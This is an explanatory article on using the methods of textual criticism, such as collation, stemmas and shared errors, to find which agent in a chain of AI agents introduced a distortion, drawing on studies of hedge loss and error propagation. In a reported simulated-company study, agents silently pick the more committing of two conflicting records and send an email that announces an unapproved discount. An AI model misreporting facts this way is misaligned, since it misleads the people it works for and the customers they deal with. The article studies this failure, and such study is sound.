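# Locating where distortion entered chains of AI agents with the methods of textual criticism

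## The problem and the evidence that survives

Textual criticism is the study of how texts change as people copy them. Before printing, works survived only through handwritten copies, and copyists made mistakes, repaired what looked wrong to them and passed on the result. Textual critics use the surviving copies to work out which descended from which, and roughly where each change entered. Chains of AI agents pose a similar problem. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, often with tools such as a search engine or a database. Developers connect agents so that one agent's report becomes the next agent's input, and the wording changes along the way, sometimes with the meaning. Someone who finds a false statement at the end wants to know where it entered. Whether the critics' methods can help depends largely on which texts survive.

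In an invented example, a maintenance team's memo says, "Two of our five sites have reported leaks. The new valves may be the cause; testing is not finished." A research agent condenses this to "Two of five sites report leaks, possibly because of the new valves." A summarising agent, which sees only the condensed note, writes, "Leaks at two of five sites are linked to the new valves." A drafting agent then tells the supplier, "Your valves caused leaks at all five sites."

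The letter is confident and false. All three agents changed the memo, in different places. The research agent left out the fact that testing was unfinished, a detail that might have made the other two more careful. The summarising agent then dropped "possibly", and the drafting agent turned a link into a cause and two sites into five. So it helps to ask which agent made each change. A *distortion* is a change in what a text says that arises while agents pass it on, such as a wrong number, a lost hedge or an added claim. A *hop* is one transfer, in which an agent receives a text and produces the text that the next agent receives. The memo is the *source document*, the text before any agent handled it.

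Real memory products show the same pattern as the invented valve example. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two of them, mem0 and LangMem, which rewrite conversations into short stored "facts" for agents to consult later. In one test, somebody mentions in passing that Alice is an administrator, and Alice later loses that status in a session the store never sees. Both products kept a flat statement that Alice had been promoted. An agent ruling on access requests then wrongly granted 69% of them when it relied on mem0's record and 75% when it relied on LangMem's. The test was small, with four sessions of four requests for each product. Comparing texts can locate where the rewriting removed the tentative phrasing, but it can't locate where the remark became false, because that happened outside the chain, when Alice lost her administrator status.

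### Pipelines and their shapes

An agent pipeline is a set of agents and the routes by which text travels among them. The routes determine how many texts an agent could have been working from.

In a chain, each agent works from the text of the agent before it, as in the valve example. *ST-EVO* (2026) lists MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems for writing software, as chains. Information lost in a strict chain stays lost, since no later agent can go back to the text that contained it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured this loss with agents that each left a note for the next. Most of the loss over eight agents arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous note. An agent that could read the underlying record recovered most of the lost information.

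In a branching tree, one text goes to several agents, and each may pass its output on. Critics draw trees because manuscripts mostly spread this way, but agent "trees" often run in the opposite direction. In the tree that *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) describes, eight agents pass their outputs to four, those four to two, and those two to one, so every agent after the first eight writes from more than one text. To a textual critic, this is a merging graph, which is much harder to analyze. The word "chain" can mislead too, because each agent in the same paper's chain sees the answers of all the agents before it.

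Merging is common in practice. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends that most teams start with an orchestrator, a lead agent that hands out subtasks and combines the results. The guide warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs. It also describes shared memory, where agents read from and write to a common store without a coordinator. Any entry in the store might have influenced any later output, so it hardly makes sense to speak of a route. Real systems mix these designs, and a single letter to a supplier may have passed through all of them.

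### What a textual critic does

Critics call each surviving copy of a text a *witness*, and the text that a copyist worked from is that copyist's *exemplar*. A *reading* is what a witness has at a given place in the text. A reading that departs from the exemplar is an *innovation*, whether the copyist made a mistake or meant to improve the text. To compare witnesses, critics line them up in a table called a *collation*, from which they infer a *stemma*, a diagram of which versions descend from which, including lost ones. Roelli (2020), in *Handbook of Stemmatology*, insists that a stemma is always a hypothesis.

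Paolo Chiesa works through a small example in Roelli's handbook, the *Apocolocyntosis*, Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius. Three main manuscripts survive, from St. Gallen (S), Valenciennes (V) and London (L). Here is a collation of four places.

| Seneca's presumed wording | S | V | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| erat resonante | fratrae sonante | erat resonante | erat resonante |
| ac talibus | ac talibus | actibus | actibus |
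| mimum | mimum | nimium | nimium |
| Fabam | famam or fama | famam or fama | famam or fama |

In the first row, S has gibberish where V and L make sense, so V and L cannot be copies of S. V and L also have errors of their own, and Chiesa concludes that none of the three was copied from another.

The second row is the main evidence that V and L are related. "Ac talibus" means "and such", said of the many distinguished men whom Claudius had killed; "actibus" makes no sense there. Two copyists are unlikely to have produced the same nonsense separately, so Chiesa infers that V and L both descend from a lost manuscript, α, that contained the error. The third row is much weaker evidence, because "mimum" is a rare word and "nimium" a very common one, and two copyists could each have replaced the first with the second independently. Critics have to allow for such *coincident errors* everywhere.

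All three manuscripts are wrong in the last row, where a reference to a low theatrical farce has become the Latin word for "fame". They must therefore descend from a lost copy, ω, that already had the mistake. ω is the *archetype*, the latest common ancestor of all surviving witnesses, and because it contains an error that Seneca would not have made, it is not his original. The stemma has ω at the top, with S on one side and α on the other, and V and L below α. It also shows that "actibus" entered between ω and α, before the lines leading to V and L split.

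### Recovering an original, locating a change

For a long time, textual critics located errors in order to recover the original text. Paul Maas's *Textkritik* (1927), which became the standard statement of the method, described the critic's task as producing a text as close as possible to the author's own. *A digital perspective on the role of a stemma* (Kapitan 2025) compares two dictionary definitions of the field, one about recovering a lost original and the other about reconstructing how a text was handed down. Kapitan leans toward the second, as does an auditor of agent chains, for more practical reasons.

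An auditor, here anyone who examines a pipeline after the fact, often already has the original. The maintenance memo, for example, is in somebody's inbox. The auditor can then skip what Roelli considers often the most difficult step in the critic's work, finding the *root*, the point in the tree from which all the copies descend. Without a root, a tree shows which witnesses belong together but not the direction of copying. The source document serves as the root, and having it also settles most questions about which of two readings came first.

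Editors and auditors also value evidence differently. If one surviving manuscript is a copy of another, an editor can set the copy aside because it adds nothing about the original. An auditor wants that copy, because each intermediate text narrows the stretch in which a change could have happened. A single line in a stemma may also represent any number of lost copies. That matters little to an editor of Seneca, but it may matter a great deal to an auditor, because "somewhere between ω and α" could cover five agents built by three different teams.

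Sometimes the auditor, like the editor of Seneca, has no original. The conversation behind a stored memory may be gone, or a web page may have changed since an agent read it.

### Four states of the evidence

What an auditor can establish depends on what is left, and four situations cover most of the ground.

The easiest case is when the *full log* survives, with every text that every agent received and produced, in order. For the valve memo, the auditor can read the four texts in sequence and see "possibly" disappear at the second hop, without having to reconstruct a family tree. But Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) caution in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies, that detailed logs do not necessarily contain sufficient evidence. An agent may have read six documents before writing one sentence, and a plain transcript lists all six without linking the sentence to any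 of them. *LMLineage* (2026) proposes a tool to supply that link from the recorded inputs.

Some doubt never reaches the log because no agent wrote it down. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that an agent almost evenly split between two answers can send exactly the same message as an agent sure of one. The log then contains no hedge whose loss anyone could trace. Finding a distortion also doesn't establish why a run failed. To find the cause, investigators look for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, which may be at a different hop from the distortion.

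Often the auditor knows the graph but is missing some of the texts. Developers usually declare in a configuration file which agents may write to which, so the operator knows the layout before anything runs. *MESA* (2026) notes that the declared layout shows which messages are possible, but routing decisions during the run determine which ones feed the final output.

Suppose nobody kept the summarising agent's text about the valves. The research note has "possibly" and the letter does not, so the hedge disappeared at the second hop or the third, and the auditor cannot tell which. Suppose also that the summarising agent had sent its text to an agent that makes slides, and the slide survives. It reads "Leaks at two sites linked to new valves." The slide has the correct "two", so the missing summary very probably had it too, and the drafting agent introduced "five". The critic reasons about α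 in the same way, but the auditor already knows the tree.

The same reasoning is weaker for the hedge. The slide and the letter both lack it, which suggests that the summary did too. But in *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news article down chains of 100 agents and found that hedged language had a half-life of one hop. The hedge could easily have been lost twice, once in the slide and once in the letter, just as "mimum" could have become "nimium" twice.

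In the third situation, *several outputs survive without a log*, and nobody knows which agent read what. A company might find two letters, a slide and a wiki entry about the valves, all produced by agents whose records it never had. Textual critics developed their methods for this situation. The auditor has to infer the tree from shared innovations before placing anything on it, which is harder when the agents copy accurately. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a strong model relayed material through six hops, and the final texts still supported correct answers to at least 97% of the questions about their content. A collation of such texts might hold too few changes of substance to group them.

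Last, there may be *only one final text*. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the link to the execution record is lost when people paste an agent's output into an email or a report, or when a company redacts its logs for privacy. The auditor can still list what changed by comparing the letter with the source document, but cannot tell from the letter alone which of the three agents turned two sites into five, and there is no second witness to compare it with. Nian and colleagues therefore have each agent leave a hidden statistical signature in its choice of words, which an auditor with the right keys can detect later. This works only if somebody decides to do it before the text is written.

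### How far anyone has taken the idea

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a case of stemmatic reconstruction applied to a working agent pipeline, which would mean collating the saved outputs of deployed agents, inferring a stemma and using it to locate where a distortion entered. Researchers have run simulations in which language models act as the copyists, but these do not audit a system that people use.

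The most closely related work reconstructs family trees of the models themselves. *Stemma* (2026) explicitly draws the analogy with textual criticism, treating models as manuscripts, the questions put to them as places in the text, and their decisions as readings. It also adopts the rule that a decision is poor evidence of kinship if unrelated models readily reproduce it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to recover which models were trained from which others, and notes that an earlier method based on models' outputs yields a tree with no root. Textual critics' old difficulties therefore also arise with language models. But this work traces the descent of models through further training, not the path of a memo through a pipeline.

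The method may carry over to agent pipelines, but there are reasons for doubt. Howe and Windram (2011), in *Phylomemetics*, who apply the tree-building programs of evolutionary biology to manuscripts, give two general conditions: something must replicate with changes, and each change must pass stably to later generations. Agent pipelines plainly meet the first condition. It is much less certain that they meet the second, because an agent that rephrases everything may overwrite the change that would have shown where its text came from. Graphs in which branches merge add the problem of *contamination*, the critics' term for mixing readings from several exemplars. *Testing stemmata against the evidence* (2026) still lists contamination, along with missing text, among the open problems in the study of manuscripts.

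## What language models change when they pass text on

Researchers have mostly used a version of the telephone game to study how texts change as language models pass them on. They give a model a text with an instruction such as "rephrase this", give the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeat. They keep every intermediate text, so they can see where each change happened. An auditor who has only some of the texts from a chain can use these results to judge which changes are likely, and how early.

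### Which facts disappear first

Ghafouri and Ferrara sent a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries down their 100-agent chains. They marked 26 pieces of information in it and ran the chain 100 times, with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash as every agent. On average, about nine of the 26 items, or 34%, reached the end. Almost all of the loss happened within the first 20 hops. The kinds of information disappeared in a fairly clear order. In the table, the half-life is the number of hops by which half the items of a given kind had disappeared.

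| Kind of information | Half-life in hops | Still present after 100 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges, and opinions attributed to officials | 1 | under 25% |
| Quotations, percentages, durations | 1 to 3 | under 25% |
| Vote counts, dates, names of people | 7 to 57 | 25 to 50% |
| Organisations, sums of money, quantities | over 100 | 50% or more |
| Place names | over 100 | 100% |

An auditor can use this order to make a first guess about where a detail was lost. If a hedge is missing at the end of a chain like this one and no intermediate text survives, the first hop is the most likely place for the loss. A missing date is much harder to place because it could have been lost at any of dozens of hops.

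The final texts were also short, at about 50 words, and Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the agents mostly deleted information instead of replacing it. They then asked one more agent to write up the last message for a human reader. The number of surviving items stayed about the same, as one would expect, since that agent had only that message to work from.

These loss rates partly reflect the instruction, which read, "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". A sensible person summarising an article about a library budget would also leave out a good deal. Heavy loss isn't inevitable, since the agents in *Faithful, Not Corrective* lost very little over six hops.

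### A pull towards the middle

In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners and weight. The most cautious used words such as "speculative", and the boldest used the phrase "mathematical fact". As the agents passed the versions on, they made the cautious ones more assertive and the bold ones less so. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the versions scored between 2.4 and 7.2 at the start. After 100 hops, all scored close to 4.4, within 0.6 points of one another.

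Researchers call such an end point an *attractor*. The idea comes from cultural attraction theory, which studies why ideas and stories drift towards certain stable forms as people pass them on. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) brought it to language models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They ran chains of 50 agents with six older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, starting from 20 different texts. At each step they scored the text for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

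To find an attractor, they fitted a straight line to the results:

y = I + s·x

Here x is the score of the starting text, y is the score at the end of the chain, and I and s are the intercept and slope of the line. If the output then went through a second chain of the same kind, a third and so on, its score after k chains would be

l + sᵏ(x − l), where l = I / (1 − s).

When s is between −1 and 1, sᵏ shrinks towards zero as k grows, and the score settles at l, the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. At a strength of 1, the starting text makes no difference to the final score, and at 0 the differences between starting texts don't shrink at all.

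In the sweetener passages, the five bolder versions began 3.06 points above the five more cautious ones and ended 0.25 points above them. About 8% of the original difference remained, which gives rough estimates of 0.08 for s and 0.92 for the strength.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Attractors were strongest when agents had to continue a text, weaker when they had to take inspiration from it, and weakest when they had to rephrase it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties. The method fits one straight line, so it always produces a single end point. It therefore can't represent the results for the two Llama 3 models, where positivity settled into two separate groups.

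Language models change a text's structure as well as its tone when they pass it on. Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested a balanced passage about data privacy that set out three viewpoints. After 100 hops, fewer than one of the three viewpoints survived on average, and the texts had gained lists.

These changes destroy evidence. An auditor can't tell from a report's moderately confident tone whether it started as a guess or as a firm finding. Texts with different origins also come to resemble one another, so shared errors become weaker evidence of common descent.

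### How much depends on the instruction

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. Each round is two hops. In the original version of one news item, a lorry driver is fined after slabs fall off the lorry and wreck a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus is fined $50,000. After 50, the bus has received $50,000 in compensation, and there has been an explosion. After 100, the compensation goes to a small car.

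Unlike the losses in the library article, these changes leave the story about as long and still sounding complete, but its contents are wrong. They are also easier to trace, which makes them the kind of innovation a textual critic hopes to find. Two models are unlikely to invent the same explosion separately, and the explosion that had appeared by round 50 was still there at round 100.

Factual accuracy in news articles fell four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. When each round passed through four other languages, with two models sharing the work, only about 5% of the factual content was still accurate after ten rounds. The main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, are small and old, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The settings that raised or lowered the rates are more informative. One setting, *temperature*, controls how much randomness goes into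 a model's choice of words. With the temperature near zero, accuracy in a French chain dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, while at the highest setting it kept falling. A prompt that forbade additions and omissions also preserved more than a simple request to translate.

A change of instruction can matter more than the number of hops. Ghafouri and Ferrara sent social media posts about a new job, some in an anxious tone, down their chains. After 100 hops, 96% of the anxious posts still read as anxious. Then a single agent, asked to share the text with a human reader, reduced that to 27%, and more than half of the posts read as hopeful. Agents in real pipelines usually have different instructions, so it makes sense for an auditor to look first at the hops where the task or the audience changes.

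### Errors in long editing jobs

Summaries and paraphrases necessarily change the wording, but an edit should change only what was requested. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests whether language models leave the rest of a document unchanged. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

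Their method needs no answer key. They ask a model for an edit and then for its reverse, so a perfect editor would return the original. For instance, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. Ten such round trips make 20 edits, each in a fresh session. A program written for the document's field then compares the content of the final version with the original. If 200 grams of butter in a recipe has become 800, the score drops sharply, but a change to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower it.

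The best model Laban and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8% after two edits and 80.9% after 20. Claude 4.6 Opus ended at 73.1% and GPT 5.4 at 71.5%. The average loss was about 25% for these three models and 50% for all 19. Companies have released newer models since. Losses also varied by field, and 17 of the 19 models kept Python code almost perfectly intact. The four models that were also tested with tools for reading files, writing them and running code did slightly worse with the tools.

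Laban and colleagues describe the errors as "sparse but severe". This pattern suits textual criticism better than the results with the library article do. If a model alters one amount in a ledger and leaves most of the rest alone, a collation will show the change plainly, and a later editor with no reason to doubt the new amount will probably keep it. The benchmark locates errors only roughly, because it scores a document after each round trip, and you can't tell from a lower score whether the edit or its reversal caused the damage.

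Short tests are a poor guide to how models perform in long chains. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after two edits, 91.5% and 91.1%, but 48.3% and 64.1% after 20. Perez and colleagues found a similar pattern with toxicity. Mistral 7B did better than the smaller Llama 3 model after one step but much worse after nine.

### Doubt and approval in a simulated company

In most of these experiments every agent has the same job. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) instead simulated workplaces in which agents have different roles and a further agent audits the results. In one, a finance manager says in a meeting that he is personally inclined to support an 18% discount for a customer, which the pricing committee has not approved. Agents turn the meeting transcript into a summary of the deal, an entry in the customer database, a sales forecast and an email to the customer, and they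 go through some of these documents a second time. *EAIR* ran this scenario 150 times with ten models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. A separate model judged each document and had to quote the words that supported its verdict.

Of the 146 first summaries that the judge could assess, 137 (93.8%) left out the manager's hedge. At each stage, only 0 to 3.3% of documents got the scope of the offer wrong. These models are much newer than those in the translation chains, but they still dropped the hedge while keeping the plain facts, as Gemini 3.0 Flash did with the library article.

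Errors about whether anyone had approved the discount followed another pattern. Only 2.1% of the first summaries got this wrong, but 28.7% of the database entries did. In 41 runs, the error first appeared in the database's status field, which allowed only four values. None of them could probably express "the manager likes it, but the committee hasn't decided", in which case the format of the record contributed to these errors as much as the model that filled it in.

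The share of documents that misstated the manager's doubt fell from 93.8% in the first summaries to 54.9% in the database entries. The hedge could not have come back so often if each agent had only condensed the document before it, so later agents must have drawn on other information or added caution of their own. An auditor therefore can't assume that something missing at one hop will also be missing at later ones.

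In 50 runs, an agent had to merge a database entry and a deal summary that contradicted each other. It chose the version that committed the company further in 41 of those runs and never flagged the conflict. In one recorded run, the first summary dropped the manager's doubt, and the database recorded a review that nobody had requested. The next two documents correctly kept the requirement for approval. The final merge then produced an email announcing that the discount had been approved, although the agent that sent it had noticed earlier that the approval was missing. The false claim entered at the last step, but it might never have arisen if the first summary had kept the manager's doubt.

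Of the 150 runs, 38 (25.3%) ended with an email that misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. The rate ranged from 6.7% for Grok 4.3 to 60% for DeepSeek V3.2.

### How a wrong number turns into prose

Some errors change form as agents pass them on. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives an example from Boeing's accounts. A research agent reports the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. An analyst agent uses the wrong figure to calculate a yearly rise of 8.3%. A writing agent turns the rise into a sentence about cost pressure and supply chain trouble. A reviewing agent that has no access to the accounts approves the report because its parts agree with one another.

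The only distortion entered at the first hop. The analyst's arithmetic may have been correct, but to anyone collating the texts, the wrong cost and the wrong growth rate look like two innovations by two agents.

To measure the effect, Singh and Pawar put 346 wrong numbers into the research agent's answers to 140 financial questions. They raised or lowered amounts by 15 to 40% and shifted percentages by 3 to 12 points. To find the errors after each agent, they had GPT-4o search for suspicious claims without seeing the source and had a simple program compare the numbers with the correct ones.

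| Text produced by | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop comes when the analyst turns reported numbers into calculated ones. This makes sense, because checking a growth rate requires the figures for both years. But some errors may have become undetectable because they were no longer in the text. In a separate experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, the wrong value was present in 96.8% of cases at the start, 92.2% after the analyst, 65.9% after the writer and 60.7% at the end. The agents had left out more than a third of the wrong numbers unprompted. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, but it suggests that the table partly measures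 omission.

Singh and Pawar then added gates, which are programs that check the numbers in a text against the correct ones before the next agent receives it, and attach a correction where they differ. With a gate at each of the three handoffs, 16.2% of the errors remained in the final report. A single check at the end left 58.4%, hardly better than the 60.7% with no check, because no agent was left to act on the result.

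The gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, in that order. Singh and Pawar subtract these figures from 100% to get the escape rates, which they multiply to predict survival:

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

The paper takes the rising rates as a sign that an error becomes much harder to catch once it is part of a calculation or a story. But the rate at each gate appears to be a share of all 346 errors, including those that earlier gates had already removed. Dividing by only the errors still present at each gate gives a different result.

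| Gate after | Caught, out of all errors | Errors still present | Caught, out of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | about 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | about 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | about 43% |

Calculated this way, the escape rates are about 22%, 26% and 57%. The gate after the analyst did nearly as well as the one after the researcher. The gate after the writer did worse, but the errors that reached it had already got past two other gates, so they were probably the hardest to catch. The rise in the published rates is therefore partly an effect of the earlier gates.

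The formula also multiplies the rates, which wrongly assumes that an error missed by one gate is as likely as any other to be caught by the next. 23.1% of the errors got past all three gates, more than twice the 10.6% that the formula predicts, and the two later gates raised the total caught by only 1.5 percentage points. If the first gate failed to recognise an error, the others usually failed as well. An auditor who plans to compare texts at several hops should likewise expect three checks of the same kind to miss many more errors than three independent ones would.

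### When later agents repair the text

Agents remove errors as well as add them. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents answer questions on ten subjects, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers. The team split every answer into individual claims and tracked each claim from one agent to the next. In 54.6% of these steps, the next agent corrected or weakened an unsupported claim, and in 7.3% it made the claim worse. In another 15.2%, it deleted a claim or corrupted a correct one.

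Over three agents, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 to 0.272, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The drop in unsupported content may be partly due to the choice of models. To six decimal places, GPT-5.3's average score matches the average for first agents, and Llama 3 70B's matches the average for the last agent in a chain of three, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first and Llama always went third. Llama might have written more careful answers in any position.

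The evidence of repair is clearer in the simulated company. Ma and colleagues found signs of distortion in the documents from 96 runs, and in 60 of those the agents stopped the problem before it reached the customer. In 35 of the 60, they stopped it when a sales agent was deciding whether to send the email. Most of the others involved changes in the draft or the final email.

When an agent corrects an earlier error, the recipient gets a better text, but an auditor has a harder time finding where the error entered. Suppose a checking agent with access to the maintenance memo had read the letter to the valve supplier and changed "all five sites" back to "two of our five sites". Someone with only the corrected letter couldn't tell that the drafting agent had made the mistake, and might trust that agent with the next letter. Corrections can also hide that two texts share an ancestor. If the copyist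 of the London manuscript of Seneca had noticed that "actibus" made no sense and restored "ac talibus", Chiesa would have lost the main evidence that the London and Valenciennes manuscripts share an ancestor.

Half-finished repairs leave a little more evidence of the error. In 87 of the 266 cases in which a gate intervened, Singh and Pawar found that the next agent removed the wrong number without putting in the right one. The gap shows that something happened there, but not what the wrong number was.

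### Models and copyists compared

A copyist who tries to reproduce a text word for word changes only a small part of it, while a model that summarises may change every sentence. The two also tend to leave out different things. One common slip in manuscripts is *eye-skip*, in which the copyist's eye jumps from one occurrence of a word to a later one and the copyist omits everything in between. That loss depends on where the words are, whereas the losses in the library article and the discount summaries depended on what the words said.

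| Change | In hand-copied texts | In chains of language models | Value to an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A copyist drops a word or a line by accident. | Models drop whole kinds of information, starting with hedges, as Ghafouri and Ferrara and Ma and colleagues found. | Weak evidence of descent, though a lost hedge points to an early hop. |
| Substitution | A common word replaces a rare one, as "nimium" replaced "mimum". | A lorry becomes a bus in the chains of Mohamed and colleagues, and a fine becomes compensation. | Strong evidence if the change is unusual and later texts keep it. |
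| Eye-skip | The words between two occurrences of the same word go missing. | Summaries have no close counterpart, because models leave things out by content. | In a manuscript, the repeated word explains the gap. A summary offers no such clue. |
| Deliberate correction | A copyist repairs a passage that looks wrong. | Agents fix wrong claims, tone down bold ones and sometimes spoil correct ones. | Hides the earlier error unless an intermediate text survives. |

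## Tracing descent through shared errors

Some changes that agents make are much better evidence of descent than others, and textual critics have rules for telling them apart. The rules belong to a method usually named after Karl Lachmann (1793–1851), a German classicist, though he contributed little to it. Roelli's handbook traces the method's first systematic use to Gaston Paris, a French medievalist who edited a poem on the life of St Alexis in 1872. Maas set the method out almost as a procedure in *Textkritik*, and in 1937 he added rules for working out how two manuscripts are related.

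The editor first collates the witnesses and decides, wherever they differ, which readings are innovations. Witnesses that share innovations form a group, and the way these groups nest gives the stemma. The editor sets aside any witness copied from another surviving one, then works up the stemma, reconstructing each lost ancestor from its descendants until reaching the archetype. The last step is *emendation*, correcting the archetype's own errors by informed guesswork. Where nobody can correct an error, editors put a dagger (†) in the text. All the manuscripts of Seneca's satire on Claudius, for example, seem to lack a large piece of text between chapters 7 and 8, so the loss had already happened in the archetype.

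An auditor who has the source document mainly needs the first half of this procedure, from the collation to the stemma.

### Five reports on one pilot

In another invented example, a source document, S, states that a pilot scheme "may cut costs by 4.7% at two of three sites, subject to audit". Agents pass this claim on, nobody keeps the logs, and five reports, A to E, turn up later.

| | S | A | B | C | D | E |
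|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | may | may | may | may | may | may |
| Saving | 4.7% | 47% | 47% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Sites | two of three | all three | all three | all three | two of three | two of three |
| Condition | subject to audit | subject to audit | subject to audit | subject to audit | none | none |

A, B and C share the error "all three sites". The simplest explanation is that one agent made the mistake and that all three reports descend from its text, a lost report X. A and B also share the figure of 47%, so they probably descend from a second lost report, Y, which came from X. D and E both lack the audit condition, which suggests a third lost report, Z. Here is the resulting stemma.

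```
S
├── X  ("all three sites")
│   ├── Y  ("47%")
│   │   ├── A
│   │   └── B
│   └── C
└── Z  (audit condition missing)
    ├── D
    └── E
```

"Two of three" became "all three" somewhere between S and X. The decimal point disappeared between X and Y, and the audit condition disappeared between S and Z. Someone investigating the 47% can ignore every agent on the Z side. They can also ignore the agents between S and X, because C descends from X and still has 4.7%.

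### Why correct readings prove nothing

C, D and E all have the correct 4.7% because S had it. Three separate lines of agents could each have preserved the figure without seeing the others' work, so sharing it doesn't show that the three reports form a group. The same is true of "may", which all five reports share. Such agreement shows only that the reports descend from S, which was already known. According to Roelli's handbook, the French classicist Paul Lejay insisted around 1900 that only shared innovations show that texts belong to the same family.

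If four manuscripts regularly divide into two pairs, each pair need not descend from its own lost copy, because one pair may simply have kept the original text. Even Gaston Paris made the mistake of writing that each pair must, when he explained the method. In the row for the sites, A, B and C differ from D and E, but only the first three share an error. The only evidence that D and E have a common ancestor other than S is the missing audit condition.

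Taking a majority vote doesn't work either. Three of the five reports have the wrong reading, "all three sites", but they all got it from X, so together they should count as one report.

### Errors that join and errors that separate

Maas distinguished two kinds of error that show how witnesses are related. A *joining error* is one that two copyists would hardly make independently, so witnesses that share it must be related. A *separating error* is one that a copyist could hardly undo, so a witness that lacks it can't be a copy of one that has it. How likely copyists are to make an error independently and how easily they could undo it are separate properties, as the philologist Paolo Divizia showed in a table that Roelli's handbook reproduces. Here is a simplified version.

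| | Hard for a copyist to undo | Easy for a copyist to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to happen twice | Joins and separates | Joins only |
| Likely to happen twice | Separates only | Does neither |

An ordinary spelling mistake belongs in the bottom right corner, since anybody might make or correct it. The missing audit condition probably belongs in the bottom left. An agent that had only D to work from couldn't know there had been an audit, so A, B and C can't be copies of D. But two agents might easily have dropped the condition independently. Divizia adds that these properties are matters of degree, so most real errors fall between the corners.

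Maas used separating errors to work out how any two witnesses are related. Either one is a copy of the other, or both descend from a lost text. A copy should contain all the significant errors of its exemplar and at least one more of its own. If each witness has a separating error that the other lacks, neither can be the other's ancestor, so both must descend from a lost text.

By this test, the evidence supports the groups in the stemma of the five reports, but none of the three lost reports is certain to have existed. C has one error, "all three sites", and A and B have that error and a further one. A and B could therefore descend from C itself, in which case X is C rather than a lost report. A and B also have identical readings, so one may be a copy of the other, and the same is true of D and E. A separating error in C would settle the matter for X. If C had rounded the saving to "about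 5%", for example, it could hardly be the source of A and B, because an agent that read that figure would be very unlikely to write "47%".

Critics sometimes find better proof in physical accidents. A speck of straw was stuck to a page of L, a manuscript of Euripides, and the copyist of another manuscript, P, took it for a punctuation mark and copied it. That is very strong evidence that P came from L. A tear in a manuscript of Apuleius likewise explains gaps in many later copies. The closest equivalent in an agent pipeline might be a file that a tool cut off at its length limit. If several reports lack everything after the cut, they probably descend from the shortened file.

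The five reports differ in only three places, and many critics would hesitate to draw a tree from so little. Jacques Froger, a Benedictine who worked on automating the method in the 1960s, complained that scholars who accept only the best errors end up with absurdly few. Careful copyists make the shortage worse. A study by Marchetti, which Roelli's handbook summarises, compared five manuscripts of Dante's *Commedia* with the manuscripts their copyists had worked from. These professionals introduced a new significant error only about once in 800 lines. A business memo is much shorter than that, so an agent that copied as carefully would usually add no significant error of its own.

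Divizia has proposed that where copyists transmitted the same set of short works together, a critic can treat the set as one long text and pool the errors. An auditor could try this with a batch of memos that all went through the same agents. The method only works if the memos took the same route, which a pipeline that chooses its routes during the run may not guarantee.

### What the method takes for granted

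The stemma also depends on three assumptions: each agent worked from a single text, no two agents made the same innovation independently, and no agent silently corrected an error. Agents can violate all three, and each violation misleads the auditor differently.

A silent repair makes an error seem to have entered later than it did. Suppose the agent that wrote B received "47%", guessed that a decimal point was missing and wrote "4.7%". Only A would then have the wrong figure, and an auditor would conclude that the error arose on the way to A, when it actually arose earlier, in Y.

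Coincident errors have the opposite effect. If the agents behind D and E dropped the audit condition independently, Z never existed, and the auditor would blame one early agent for something that two later ones did. This risk makes the link between D and E the least certain part of the tree, because a condition like "subject to audit" may be lost as easily as the hedges in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains.

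Assuming that each copy has a single exemplar rules out contamination, the mixing of readings from different exemplars, which Maas thought had no remedy. A copyist who compares two exemplars and takes the better reading from each may produce a text with no visible errors, so that even the most contaminated witness appears uncontaminated.

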